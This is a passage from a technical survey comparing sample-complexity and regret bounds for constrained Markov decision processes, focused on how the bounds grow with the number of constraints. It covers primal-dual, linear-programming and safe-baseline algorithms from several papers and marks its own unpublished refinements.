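*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) had already shown linear growth in m under strict feasibility. Its algorithm is model-free, so it learns without estimating the transition probabilities. Buckley and colleagues list its bound as m·SA/((1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²) and take this as a sign that their own m³ dependence may not be optimal. Vaswani and colleagues add that the analysis also involves other problem-dependent quantities, which can be large.

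Under relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues give the power of the horizon term 1/(1−γ) in this bound as 4, and Buckley and colleagues give it as 6. The original theorem has a power of 2, but it is stated for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Converting ε to the usual scale adds 2 to the power, and converting ζ adds another 2, which gives 6. Converting ε alone would give 4. Under strict feasibility, both papers give 6.

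As published, the strict bound of Buckley and colleagues improves on that of Bai and colleagues only if m² is less than 1/(1−γ). That allows up to three constraints for γ = 0.9 and nine for γ = 0.99. With the corrected Δ, it is better by a factor of 1/(1−γ) for every m. (These comparisons ignore constants and logarithms and do not come from a cited paper.)

Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, handle problems with too many states to list by describing each state and action with d features. They assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Their bounds contain d² and no S, but cover only a single constraint. (Buckley and colleagues use d for the number of constraints.) The table leaves out logarithms other than log m.

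| Bound | Constraints | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility | Price in S | Price in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | several | S²A·log m/((1−γ)³ε²) | none given | S² | log m |
| Vaswani and colleagues | one | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | S | not covered |
| Bai and colleagues | several | m·SA/((1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²) | m·SA/((1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²) | S | m |
| Buckley and colleagues, as published | several | m·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | S | m or m³ |
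| Buckley and colleagues, with the corrected Δ | several | m·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m·SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | S | m |
| Liu and colleagues, d features | one | d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²) | none | not covered |

Under relaxed feasibility, a user with several constraints can thus choose between an extra factor of S and a factor of m. Buckley and colleagues argue that m is usually much smaller than S because people design constraints by hand. This is plausible for a network. A hundred flows with 20 possible queue lengths each have 20¹⁰⁰ joint states but only a hundred waiting limits. The argument fails for intersectional fairness, where the constraints come from combinations of groups rather than being written individually.

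Constants also affect which bound is smaller. For the small problem with 20 states, the published constants of Buckley and colleagues give about 3.1 × 10¹² samples for one constraint and 1.2 × 10¹⁴ for a hundred. Both figures are higher than those from the bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues for an episodic problem of the same size, so the smaller power of S does not help here, even with one constraint. However, the discounted bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues holds only for ε below 0.22γ/√(S(1−γ)), which is 0.14 in this problem and shrinks as states are added. Buckley and colleagues allow any ε up to 1/(1−γ).

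### Can an algorithm do without the cover?

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues clips its Lagrange multiplier to an interval but doesn't round it to a grid. It uses one procedure to find a good policy for the multiplier-weighted reward and another to estimate that policy's cost, both with the same stored samples. The second procedure is necessary because an accurate value for the weighted reward doesn't guarantee accurate values for the reward and the cost separately, since their errors can cancel.

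Liu and colleagues compare their result with an online algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, whose regret bound converts to a sample count with d³ instead of d². They attribute the extra d to proving that the estimates are uniformly accurate, and they avoid it by evaluating each policy separately. The extra d resembles the extra S of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues and the m of Buckley and colleagues, since each comes from requiring accuracy over a set of possibilities and grows with the dimension of that set. The extra d was avoidable, which gives some reason to suspect that the m is too. It doesn't establish this, because the proof by Liu and colleagues handles only one Lagrange multiplier.

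With m constraints, their method would need m cost evaluations per round, and a union bound over these would add only log m. The error of the planning step is proportional to the range of the price-weighted reward, which doesn't grow with m if the prices sum to at most U. The remaining question is whether the planner's guarantee would hold for price vectors that depend on the stored samples without a cover over all of them. If a cover were necessary, it would still need at most d dimensions, because every price-weighted cost is a combination of the same d features. (This extension to m constraints does not come from a cited paper.)

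Changing Lagrange multipliers also make it harder to improve the horizon dependence. For unconstrained linear problems, Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm needs only d²/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, a factor of 1/(1−γ) fewer. It chooses which states and actions to sample based on estimates of how much the value function varies. In a constrained problem, the value function changes whenever the multipliers do, so the algorithm would have to choose new states and actions in every round and couldn't reuse its earlier samples. Liu and colleagues conclude that this would increase the total number of samples, and leave removing the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) as an open problem.

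## What do regret bounds for online learning pay for each constraint?

A learner without a simulator has to violate constraints and lose reward in real episodes while it learns. If it updates its Lagrange multipliers only once per episode, it needs more episodes, as well as more computing time, when they converge slowly. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds in this section allow good episodes to offset bad ones.

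*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, the 2020 paper by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, offers the cleanest comparison because it analyses four algorithms on one problem. Every cost lies in [0,1] at each step, the learner sees noisy samples of all m costs, and violation means that of the worst constraint. All four bounds contain the same estimation term,

E = √(S·N·A·H⁴·K),

up to logarithms, where N is the largest number of next states that any state and action can lead to. (The printed theorems omit the factor A, but the lemma behind them contains it.) Any other difference in how the bounds grow with m comes from the algorithm or its proof.

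### Linear programs pay a logarithm

The first algorithm, OptCMDP, solves an extended linear program before each episode, like the online method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues. The costs are unknown here, so it also builds an interval around each estimated cost and plans with the lowest value in it. After n visits to a state and action, the half-width of a cost interval is

√(2·ln(6SAH(m+1)K/δ)/n).

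The number of constraints, m, affects the bound only through the width of the cost intervals. For S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million episodes, increasing m from one to ten thousand widens these intervals by 15 per cent. The transition intervals, which account for most of the error, don't change.

The rest of the proof treats each constraint separately. The planned policy satisfies constraint i in the optimistic model, so its real cost exceeds the limit by at most the gap between the real and optimistic values of cost i. Summed over all episodes, that gap is at most of order E. The same bound holds for every constraint, and the proof takes the maximum over the m constraints rather than adding their errors, so the bound on violation is still of order E. Regret has a bound of the same order, and the theorem covers the strong versions of both.

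OptCMDP-bonus replaces the intervals with a bonus. For each state and action, it subtracts one amount from every estimated cost to account for uncertainty about both costs and transitions. This reduces the number of variables in the linear program from the order of S²AH to SAH. The leading term of the bound stays the same, but the term that doesn't grow with K becomes much larger because the estimated costs of an episode can fall far below zero.

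The printed bounds omit the logarithm of m, although the paper defines Õ to hide only logarithms of quantities that are at most polynomial in S, A, H, K and 1/δ.

### The dual algorithm pays √m twice

Solving a large linear program before every episode takes a lot of computation, so OptDual-CMDP instead solves an ordinary Markov decision process with costs weighted by Lagrange multipliers. It again chooses the most favourable transition model within the confidence intervals. After each episode, it adds η times each constraint's estimated excess over its limit to that constraint's multiplier, then sets any negative multiplier to zero. The multipliers have no upper limit.

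Let R be the Slater bound on the sum of the optimal prices, which the paper writes as ρ. (The conversion to violation needs twice this value, which changes only constants.) The step size is

η = R/(H√(mK)),

so it already contains the factor 1/√m that the step size of Buckley and colleagues lacks. The resulting bounds are

regret ≤ E + R·H·√(mK) and violation ≤ (1 + 1/R)·√m·E,

up to constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K.

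The √m factor in the regret bound comes from the Euclidean norm of the vector of m constraint violations, as in any gradient update of the Lagrange multipliers. It appears in the multiplier term, which is separate from E and usually small. With 20 possible next states and R = 4, the multiplier term exceeds E only when there are more than 12,500 constraints.

The √m in the violation bound is more damaging because it multiplies E. To bound the violation of constraint i, the proof compares the algorithm's prices with a vector λ that has R in position i and zeros elsewhere. The estimation errors then enter through the sum Σⱼ λⱼEⱼ, where Eⱼ is the total error in cost j over all episodes. The proof bounds this sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by the length of λ times the length of the whole error vector, which gives R·√m·E. But λ has a single non-zero entry, so the sum is just R·Eᵢ, which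 is at most R·E. With this one change the violation bound becomes

violation ≤ (1 + 1/R)·E + H·√(mK),

and √m no longer multiplies the estimation error. Replacing the gradient step with exponentiated gradient, capped at a total of 2R, would also turn the remaining √m into √log m. (Neither improvement comes from a cited paper.) The dual algorithm would then depend on m only through logarithms, like the linear programs, although its guarantee would still allow cancellation.

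### The primal-dual algorithm pays m for its box

OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs even less computation per episode because it doesn't solve a planning problem. It evaluates the current policy once for the main objective and once for each constraint, then adds the results, weighting each constraint's result by its current Lagrange multiplier. It then makes actions with a lower weighted cost slightly more likely. The multipliers take a gradient step as before, but the algorithm now clips each one to the interval from 0 to R.

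The published bounds are

regret ≤ E + H²·(1 + mR)·√K and violation ≤ (1 + 1/R)·√m·E + m·H²·√K.

The new factor of m comes from the gradual policy update, whose error is proportional to the largest cost an episode can have when weighted by the Lagrange multipliers. Within the box, this weighted cost can reach H(1 + mR). Efroni and colleagues use the box to keep the weighted cost bounded, and they note that a larger cap on each multiplier would also work.

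The simplex-shaped region would work better. The paper's own Corollary 44 bounds the sum of the optimal prices by R, and the comparison vector in the violation proof also has a sum of R. Limiting the sum of the prices to 2R would therefore remove the factor m from this term. (This change, too, does not come from a cited paper.)

The table gives the values of these factors for S = N = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and R = 4. Each entry multiplies √K in the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms other than log m. The revised rows use exponentiated gradient, a limit on the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, and the estimation error of one constraint at a time.

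| Algorithm | Regret, m = 1 | Regret, m = 100 | Violation, m = 1 | Violation, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Dual, as published | 4,500 | 4,900 | 5,600 | 55,900 |
| Dual, revised | 4,500 | 4,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Primal-dual, as published | 5,000 | 44,600 | 5,700 | 65,900 |
| Primal-dual, revised | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,700 | 5,700 |

With one constraint, the algorithms are nearly equal. With a hundred, the published bounds suggest that the dual algorithm needs about 310 billion episodes to bring the average violation below 0.1, and the linear programs need 2 billion. The revised bound lowers the dual algorithm's figure to about 3 billion. Nearly all of its apparent disadvantage therefore comes from the published proof, and most of the rest comes from the factor 1 + 1/R.

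Efroni and colleagues stress that their linear-programming algorithms have bounds on the strong measures, while the algorithms that need less computation have bounds only on the weak ones. They believe this difference comes from the algorithms, not the analysis. The growth with m is a separate issue, because the revisions above remove it without changing which measure the theorem bounds.

### Two bounds that depend on the scale of the costs

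Later papers restate a 2020 bound by Brantley and colleagues as m²H³S²A/ε² samples, which corresponds to a factor of m in regret, much larger than OptCMDP's logarithmic factor. A change of norm can produce the same m², because at the 1/ε² rate, requiring the sum of all m excesses, instead of only the largest, to be at most ε can multiply the number of samples by m². (This calculation does not come from a cited paper.) The restated bound is therefore not evidence that learning to keep the worst constraint within its limit takes m² times as many samples.

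Qiu and colleagues have the opposite problem, a bound with no m at all. In their setting the losses can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and they control the prices with a drift argument instead of a cap. A simplified version, for fixed rewards and a known model, shows where m would appear. (The simplification does not come from a cited paper.)

Let the prices start at zero and take gradient steps with no upper limit. Cutting a price off at zero can only raise it, so after K episodes the price of constraint i is at least η times its summed excess. The violation is therefore at most the final price divided by η, and it remains to show that prices stay small. If πₖ is the best policy for the prices λ, comparing it with the policy that has slack ζ in every constraint gives

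Σᵢ λᵢ·gᵢ(πₖ) ≤ H − ζ·Σᵢ λᵢ.

Once the prices are large, the right-hand side is negative, and the next step pulls the price vector back towards zero. The squared length of the price vector changes in one episode by at most

2η·(H − ζ·‖λ‖) + η²·m·H²,

so the length can't rise much above H/ζ + η·m·H²/(2ζ). With η = 1/√(mK), the violation is at most H·√(mK)/ζ plus terms that don't grow with K.

The √m again comes from the length of the excess vector, which Qiu and colleagues keep bounded for any m through their scaling of the costs. Dividing costs by m to fit that scale also divides the Slater margin ζ by m. If the bound contains 1/ζ, as the simplified one does, converting it back to the original units can introduce a factor of m² instead of m, unless the user also adjusts the step size.

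### Running the price loop inside the model

The dual algorithms above update their dual variables once per real episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead gives an algorithm that runs T rounds of planning and dual updates in the estimated model before each episode, then plays the mixture of the T resulting policies. The dual variables restart from zero in every episode, so stopping the updates before they converge adds an error of at most about U·H/√T per episode, where U is the upper limit on the dual variables. Increasing T makes this error arbitrarily small but requires more computation.

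The paper covers a single constraint and explicitly leaves several to future work. Its proof of the SAH³/ε² bound for relaxed feasibility uses T of order H⁴/ε⁴, which is 100 million rounds per episode for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. However, the algorithm updates its estimated model only when the number of visits to some state and action at some step has doubled. Between updates, the loop would produce the same mixture again, so the learner could reuse it. (The paper doesn't mention this saving.)

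With several constraints, a price update whose dual regret grows like m or √m would need more rounds of the inner loop but no extra episodes. The price grid is a different matter. As in the work of Vaswani and colleagues, the algorithm rounds its price to a finite set so that the proof can use a union bound, here over three things:

- the possible visit counts at which the model was last updated
- the episode in which the learner used each estimate
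- the possible prices.

The first two contribute a logarithm of order SAH·log(SAHK), which produces the factor SAH in the bound. For one constraint, the grid has about H⁴/ε⁴ points, and the printed proof adds the logarithm of that number once. If the same counting carried over to m constraints, the factor SAH would become roughly SAH + m, and a few hundred constraints would hardly matter in a problem with SAH = 1,000.

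That count seems too low, though. The union bound runs over sequences in which each state, action and step can refer to a different episode, and different episodes can have different prices. A safe count therefore allows a separate grid point for each of the SAH combinations. For one constraint this changes only a logarithm. For m constraints, the logarithm of the number of possibilities grows like m·SAH, and the bound becomes

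m·SAH³/ε².

With the grid spacing fixed, the small problem would then need about 23 times as many episodes for a hundred constraints as for one. (The extension to m constraints and the recount do not come from a cited paper.) The same factor m appears, for the same reason, in the simulator bound of Buckley and colleagues, and it corresponds to √m in regret.

### One long run without resets

Some systems never restart, such as a network that runs for months with limits on its long-run averages. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, by Singh, Gupta and Shroff, covers this case for m costs and a single run of T steps.

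Their two-state example shows why the usual optimism fails here. State 2 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 1 gives neither. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 with an unknown probability θ above 0.5. All other transition probabilities equal 0.5. A learner that optimistically maximises reward ends up always choosing that action and spends a share 2θ/(1 + 2θ) of its time in state 2, which is 0.6 when θ = 0.75. If the limit on the average cost is 0.55, the learner's total cost over a million steps is 50,000 more than the limit allows, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

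Their algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, instead chooses a policy together with a plausible transition model in which that policy meets all m limits. The expected regret in reward and the expected excess of every cost are each of order T^(2/3). The stated rate displays only T. The agent knows all the cost functions, so estimation gives no reason for a power of m. (That inference is not from the paper.)

The theorem requires a unichain process, meaning that under every fixed policy the system settles into one recurring set of states. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) require only that some policy keeps all the states that matter in the long run recurring together. They prove strong duality under this weaker condition, even though the long-run state and action frequencies that fixed policies can achieve no longer form a convex set. Their learning algorithm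 handles one constraint and describes states and actions by features. Its regret and violation bounds grow as T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier bound with features.

Here the price update itself limits the rate. The algorithm cuts the run into K blocks of H steps, with KH = T, and keeps the price fixed within each block. Treating a block as a separate episode costs a constant amount, because the learner ignores what happens after the block ends. The total is of order T/H, which favours long blocks. But the excess of a whole block can be as large as H, so the price moves in large jumps, and the price terms in the proof are

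λ²/(2η) + η·K·H²/2.

With the best step size, they are of order H√K = √(HT), so shorter blocks make them smaller. The two terms balance at H = T^(1/3), where both equal T^(2/3). Yu and colleagues attribute this rate to controlling the Lagrange multiplier. An algorithm by Chen, Jain and Luo reaches √T in the same setting without features, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

With m constraints and gradient steps, the excess vector of a block can have length H√m, and the price terms become √(mHT). Keeping the old block length would multiply them by √m. Shortening the blocks to (T/m)^(1/3) steps balances the two costs again, at

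m^(1/3)·T^(2/3),

provided that the sum of the prices has a fixed cap. For a thousand constraints, the factor is then 10 instead of 32. Exponentiated gradient would reduce it to (log m)^(1/3). (None of these extensions comes from a cited paper.)

### The online bounds side by side

The table gives the factor that multiplies total regret and violation, not the number of episodes. Entries marked "extended" come from the calculations above, which extend theorems that cover one constraint.

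| Paper | Algorithm | m in regret | m in violation | Source of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | linear program, with intervals or bonus | √log m | √log m | union bound over cost estimates |
| Efroni and colleagues | dual | √m, in a separate term | √m | length of the excess vector; Cauchy–Schwarz over all constraints |
| Efroni and colleagues | primal-dual | m | m | box of prices |
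| Brantley and colleagues, as restated | model-based | m | m | possibly a change of norm |
| Qiu and colleagues | primal-dual with drift argument | none | none | assumption that the costs sum to at most 1 |
| Singh, Gupta and Shroff | optimistic planning, no resets | none displayed | none displayed | known costs |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* | primal-dual inside the model | √m, extended | √m, extended | price grid |
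| Yu and colleagues | primal-dual in blocks | m^(1/3), extended | m^(1/3), extended | price update once per block |

For episodic learning with several constraints, the 2020 linear programs still have the best proven dependence on m in this table. However, they require on the order of SNAH⁴/ε² episodes, which is N·H times the 2026 rate for one constraint. If the 2026 method extends to m constraints with m times as many episodes, it would require fewer than the linear programs as long as m is below N·H, which is 200 in the small problem, ignoring logarithms.

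## Do guarantees without cancellation or with zero violation pay more for each constraint?

The linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues have bounds on strong regret and strong violation that grow only like √log m. Published bounds for faster algorithms contain m or a higher power of m, but most of that growth comes from limiting each Lagrange multiplier separately, and it disappears when the algorithm limits their sum instead.

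### Why averages are not enough

The dual-regret argument bounds the errors of the mixture of all policies played. Those errors can be small even when single episodes have large ones, as happens with the router's price loop.

A smaller step size doesn't fix this. Müller and colleagues simulated a random problem with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. Changing the step size affected how fast the standard primal-dual algorithm oscillated, but not the size of the oscillations.

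A proof without cancellation therefore has to control every policy that the agent plays. One way is to make the policies and Lagrange multipliers converge. Others are to choose new multipliers in response to each policy or to keep every episode within the limits. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, also forbid cancellation between the steps of an episode, but they consider only one cost function.

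### Making policies and prices converge

Müller and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ·(entropy(π) + ½‖λ‖²).

The policy maximises this function and the prices minimise it, so the first new term favours random policies and the second favours small prices. Together they give the problem a single saddle point that attracts the iterates. The price update becomes

λᵢ ← (1 − ητ)·λᵢ + η·gᵢ(π), cut off below at 0 and above at a cap U,

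where gᵢ(π) is again the excess of cost i. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks every price a little in each round and damps the oscillation.

The proof follows a potential Φ, which adds a distance between the current policy and the regularised optimum to half the squared distance between the two price vectors. In each round

Φₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ητ)·Φₖ + η²·C,

where C is of order H³·√A·m²U² + m·(H + τU)², up to logarithms. The number of constraints enters in three places:

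- The prices start at zero and the optimum may lie anywhere in the box [0,U]^m, so Φ₁ can be as large as H·log A + m·U²/2.
- The price-weighted reward has a range of order mU on the box, and C contains its square.
- The squared length of the vector of excesses adds the term with a single m.

The errors of policy k are at most H^(3/2)·√(2Φₖ), plus a bias from the regularisation. For a known model, Müller and colleagues set τ = ε², U = H/(ζε) and η proportional to ε⁶/m. They state that the number of rounds sufficient for an error of ε is a polynomial in m and the other parameters, divided by ε¹⁰.

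Their theorem doesn't give the power of m, but we can calculate it from the proof. (The rest of this subsection does not come from a cited paper.) With the published step size η, the error settles at order √m·ε instead of ε. Making η proportional to ε⁶/m² removes the √m, and the rest of the proof then requires m^(5/2)/ε¹⁰ rounds.

Two changes to the proof reduce the number of rounds. The first is to keep the exponential decay of the starting potential, which the published proof replaces with a bound of order 1/k. This leaves m·U²/2 inside a logarithm and gives m²/ε⁸ rounds.

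The other change concerns the cap. Müller and colleagues let U grow like 1/ε because, they write, the usual argument for approximate saddle points does not apply to regularised ones. The comparison vector λ* + R·eᵢ from the dual-regret argument gets around this. Let π_τ be the best policy for the regularised problem. The saddle-point property gives, for every permitted λ,

Vᵣ(π*) − Vᵣ(π_τ) + Σⱼ λⱼ·gⱼ(π_τ) ≤ τ·(H·log A + ½‖λ‖²).

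Inserting λ* + R·eᵢ and dropping the part that is never negative leaves

gᵢ(π_τ) ≤ τ·(H·log A + 2R²)/R.

The violation is thus proportional to τ even with a fixed cap of 2R, where R is the Slater bound H/ζ, so τ can be of order ε instead of ε². Capping the sum of the Lagrange multipliers at 2R, instead of capping each one separately, also removes m² from C.

| Version of the argument | Rounds, ignoring logarithms and factors other than m and ε |
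|---|---|
| published steps, with η proportional to 1/m² | m^(5/2)/ε¹⁰ |
| keeping the exponential decay | m²/ε⁸ |
| also comparing with λ* + R·eᵢ, each price at most 2R | m²/ε⁴ |
| the same, sum of prices at most 2R | at most m/ε⁴ |

The m in the last row comes from the Euclidean length of the excesses, as it does for any gradient update of the prices.

The online version learns the model as it interacts with the environment. Its strong regret and strong violation grow like K^(13/14), which Müller and colleagues round to K^0.93. With their parameters, the starting potential contributes a term of order m^(3/2)·K^(13/14). Averaged over K episodes, this term shrinks only as K^(-1/14), so bringing the average error below ε takes on the order of m²¹/ε¹⁴ episodes. Doubling the number of constraints therefore multiplies this bound by about two million.

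Most of this growth is also avoidable. The proof counts an error of order √m·U for early episodes, although no episode can lose more than H. The starting point affects about m·K^(6/7) episodes, up to logarithms, so the total loss from it is at most H times that number. The other terms of order K^(13/14) don't contain m. The number of episodes needed is then of order m⁷/ε⁷ or 1/ε¹⁴, whichever is larger, and doubling m multiplies it by at most 128.

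### Choosing new prices for every policy

CPD-PO, the algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reaches the usual √K rate without regularisation. After each episode, it computes an optimistic estimate of every cost of the policy just played. It then sets the Lagrange multiplier for constraint i to (H+1)/ζ if the estimate for cost i exceeds the limit and to zero otherwise, rather than adjusting it gradually. In the two-flow router, the high value is 11/2.5 = 4.4, so if the router has just given every slot to flow 1, flow 1 gets a multiplier of zero and flow 2 a multiplier of 4.4.

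Many learning methods would work poorly with Lagrange multipliers that jump like this. CPD-PO therefore updates its policy with a method that Luo and colleagues designed for losses that change arbitrarily between episodes.

The jumps prevent cancellation. Suppose for a moment that the agent knows all costs and transitions. As in the dual-regret argument, the Lagrangian value of π* is at least Vᵣ(π*) whatever the prices are. The policy πₖ faces the prices that are worst for it, and these are high enough that breaking limits can't raise its value above Vᵣ(π*). In every episode,

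L(π*, λₖ) ≥ Vᵣ(π*) ≥ L(πₖ, λₖ).

The difference between the two ends is never negative, so a bound on the sum of these differences also bounds the sum of their positive parts. The lost reward in each episode is at most the difference. With estimated costs and transitions, the inequality holds up to errors that add up to order √K.

Let X be the number of combinations of state and step, which is SH if every state can occur at every step. The published bounds are, up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with K,

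strong regret ≤ (m·H³/ζ)·X·√(AK) and strong violation ≤ m·H³·X·√(AK).

The method of Luo and colleagues has regret of order H²·X·√(AK) when the loss at each step lies in [0,1]. CPD-PO runs this method on a loss weighted by the Lagrange multipliers. That loss has a range of order m·H/ζ because all m multipliers can be large at once, and the regret grows by the same factor. The sum of the multipliers also scales the errors in the estimated costs and transitions.

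### A limit on the sum of the prices removes this m

Consider a different price rule. If no estimated cost exceeds its limit, all prices are zero. Otherwise the constraint with the largest estimated excess gets the whole price U = (H+1)/ζ, and the others get nothing. This is the worst choice for the current policy among all price vectors whose entries sum to at most U. The table compares what each step of the proof needs from the two rules. (The rule and the analysis in this subsection do not come from a cited paper.)

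| Step of the proof | Each price up to U | Sum of prices up to U |
|---|---|---|
| breaking limits doesn't pay | holds | holds |
| range of the price-weighted loss | order mU | order U |
| weight on errors in costs and transitions | mU | U |
| penalty left over to bound the violation | sum of all excesses, divided by ζ | worst excess, divided by ζ |

The first row requires only that the region contain λ*, because the worst multipliers in the region then penalise a policy at least as much as λ* does. The entries of λ* sum to at most H/ζ, so the smaller region contains it.

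In the second row, a weighted sum of costs between 0 and 1 can't exceed the sum of the weights. The optimistic estimates can be slightly negative, which changes only a constant. The third row follows in the same way, because one confidence width covers the estimates of all m costs, and that width grows only logarithmically with m.

The last row is the most likely to fail, since the published proof uses a separate multiplier for every violated constraint. The proof splits the penalty into a share H/(H+1), which is enough to offset any reward gained by violating constraints, and a remaining share 1/(H+1). Under the new rule, the whole penalty is U times the largest violation, so the remaining share is the largest violation divided by ζ. The split still works because the multipliers in the first share can be any vector with a sum of at most H/ζ, including λ*.

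Every step passes, and the bounds become

strong regret ≤ (H³/ζ)·X·√(AK) and strong violation ≤ H³·X·√(AK),

with m only in logarithms. For a hundred constraints this saves a factor of 100 in the bounds and 10,000 in the number of episodes.

The new violation bound is also stronger because it covers the sum over episodes of the largest excess in each episode, not only the largest of the m separate sums. With a bound of B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed at least one limit by more than ε, compared with mB/ε under the usual measure.

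Even without the factor m, CPD-PO needs far more episodes than a linear program. In the small problem with S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and m = 100, its violation bound is about 45 million·√K as published and 450,000·√K as revised, compared with 4,500·√K for the linear programs of Efroni and colleagues. The remaining gap comes from the powers of H. CPD-PO's advantage is that it never optimises over all state-action frequencies at once.

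### Staying optimistic without prices

Two of the three algorithms in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) use no Lagrange multipliers during learning. The losses can change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs come from a fixed distribution. The paper compares the agent with the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints.

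The first algorithm, SV-OPS, keeps a set of policies that would meet every limit if costs were the lowest consistent with the data. After each episode, it adjusts its policy to the observed losses and then moves to the nearest policy in this set. With high probability, the set always contains every policy that really meets the limits, so the constraints never exclude the best of them. As the estimates improve, the set shrinks towards only those policies.

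The regret bound is of order H·X·√(AK·ln(KXA/δ)) and contains no m. The strong violation bound is

H·X·√(AK·ln(KXAm/δ)),

because all m cost estimates have to be accurate together. With X = 200, A = 5, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to ten thousand raises it by 18 per cent. SV-OPS doesn't even need a Slater margin, only one policy that meets the limits. It does have to solve a convex program in every episode.

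### Keeping every episode safe

An agent that must respect every limit from the first episode can't rely on optimism. S-OPS, the second algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, starts with a baseline policy known to be safe and that policy's expected costs β. In each episode, it randomly follows either the baseline or the policy that SV-OPS would choose. "Safe" refers to the expected costs of this random choice, so the SV-OPS policy may itself break a limit.

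Let wᵢ be the highest value of cost i for the candidate that the data allow. If some wᵢ exceeds its limit, S-OPS plays the baseline with probability

max over i with wᵢ > bᵢ of (wᵢ − bᵢ)/(wᵢ − βᵢ).

Suppose the router's baseline gives 5.5 slots to flow 1 and 4.5 to flow 2, so the flows wait in 4.5 and 5.5 slots. For the candidate, the data allow waits of up to 7.5 and 9, against limits of 7 and 8. Flow 1 requires a baseline probability of 0.5/3 = 0.17 and flow 2 requires 1/3.5 = 0.29. The router plays the baseline with probability 0.29, which covers both flows. (The numbers are invented.)

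The maximum appears in place of a sum because a single baseline leaves slack in all constraints at once. This is also why the optimal multipliers have a bounded sum. If each constraint had its own baseline, with no slack in the other constraints, the required probabilities would add up. With equal margins and uncertainties, the odds of playing some baseline would be m times as high. (This variant does not come from a cited paper.)

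Let d be the baseline's margin, the smallest gap between a constraint's limit and the known bound on the baseline's cost. For d below 1, Stradi and colleagues prove a regret bound of order H³·X·√(AK)/d², where m appears only in a logarithmic factor.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improve the leading term for the same algorithm to H²·X·√(AK)/d. If p is the probability of playing the baseline and e the largest estimated excess of the candidate, the mixing rule implies

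p·d ≤ (1 − p)·e.

The estimated excess is thus weighted by how often the agent plays the candidate, and those are the episodes that reduce the uncertainty. The older proof did not use this weighting, which made its bound larger by a further factor of order H/d. The number of constraints does not appear in the leading term in either proof, because e is a maximum over the constraints.

### Searching for a safer baseline

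A cautious baseline can have a margin d far below the Slater margin ζ. The new algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, MA-OPS, first looks for a better one. It repeatedly solves a linear program for the policy with the largest possible margin under optimistic estimates, and evaluates that policy under pessimistic ones. Until the search ends, it mixes the policy with the old baseline to stay safe. It stops when it has a baseline whose guaranteed margin is at least half of the optimistic estimate of ζ, and then runs S-OPS. The regret is of order

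H²·X·√(AK)/ζ + H²·X³·A/(dζ),

again with m only in logarithms. Each constraint adds one row to the linear program for the margin.

The second term can be large. In the small problem with X = 200, d = 0.25 and ζ = 2.5, MA-OPS has a better bound than S-OPS only after about 900 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that any algorithm that keeps every episode safe with high probability can suffer a regret of order

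√K/ζ + 1/(dζ).

The first term comes from a case where an action with a low loss has an expected cost either exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it. The agent can't reliably tell these cases apart within K episodes. To be safe in the second case, it must give worse actions a probability of about 1/(ζ√K). It therefore gives them the same probability in the first case, where this is unnecessary, and loses √K/ζ in total.

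The second term comes from two actions with low losses, only one of which is safe to play all the time. Until the agent knows which one, it can play them with a combined probability of only about d/ζ. Each play of either action provides information of order ζ², so an episode provides about dζ. The agent therefore needs about 1/(dζ) episodes to identify the safe action, and it loses a constant amount in each.

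These examples have one state, one step per episode and one constraint. They show that the dependence on K, d and ζ is unavoidable, but they don't directly show how the bounds depend on m. Stradi and colleagues had already proved the first term, also with a single constraint, for any algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than √K.

### When no safe policy is known

The third algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, CV-OPS, assumes only that a policy with slack exists. It searches for one using two opposing learners. One chooses policies to keep a weighted sum of the costs low, and the other shifts the weights towards the most violated constraints. Once the average slack is clearly positive, CV-OPS runs S-OPS with the mixture of the policies played so far as the baseline. Violations occur only during the search, so the bound on their total doesn't grow with K.

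The stated bound on this total is proportional to

H·(C_P + C_D + H)⁴/ζ⁴,

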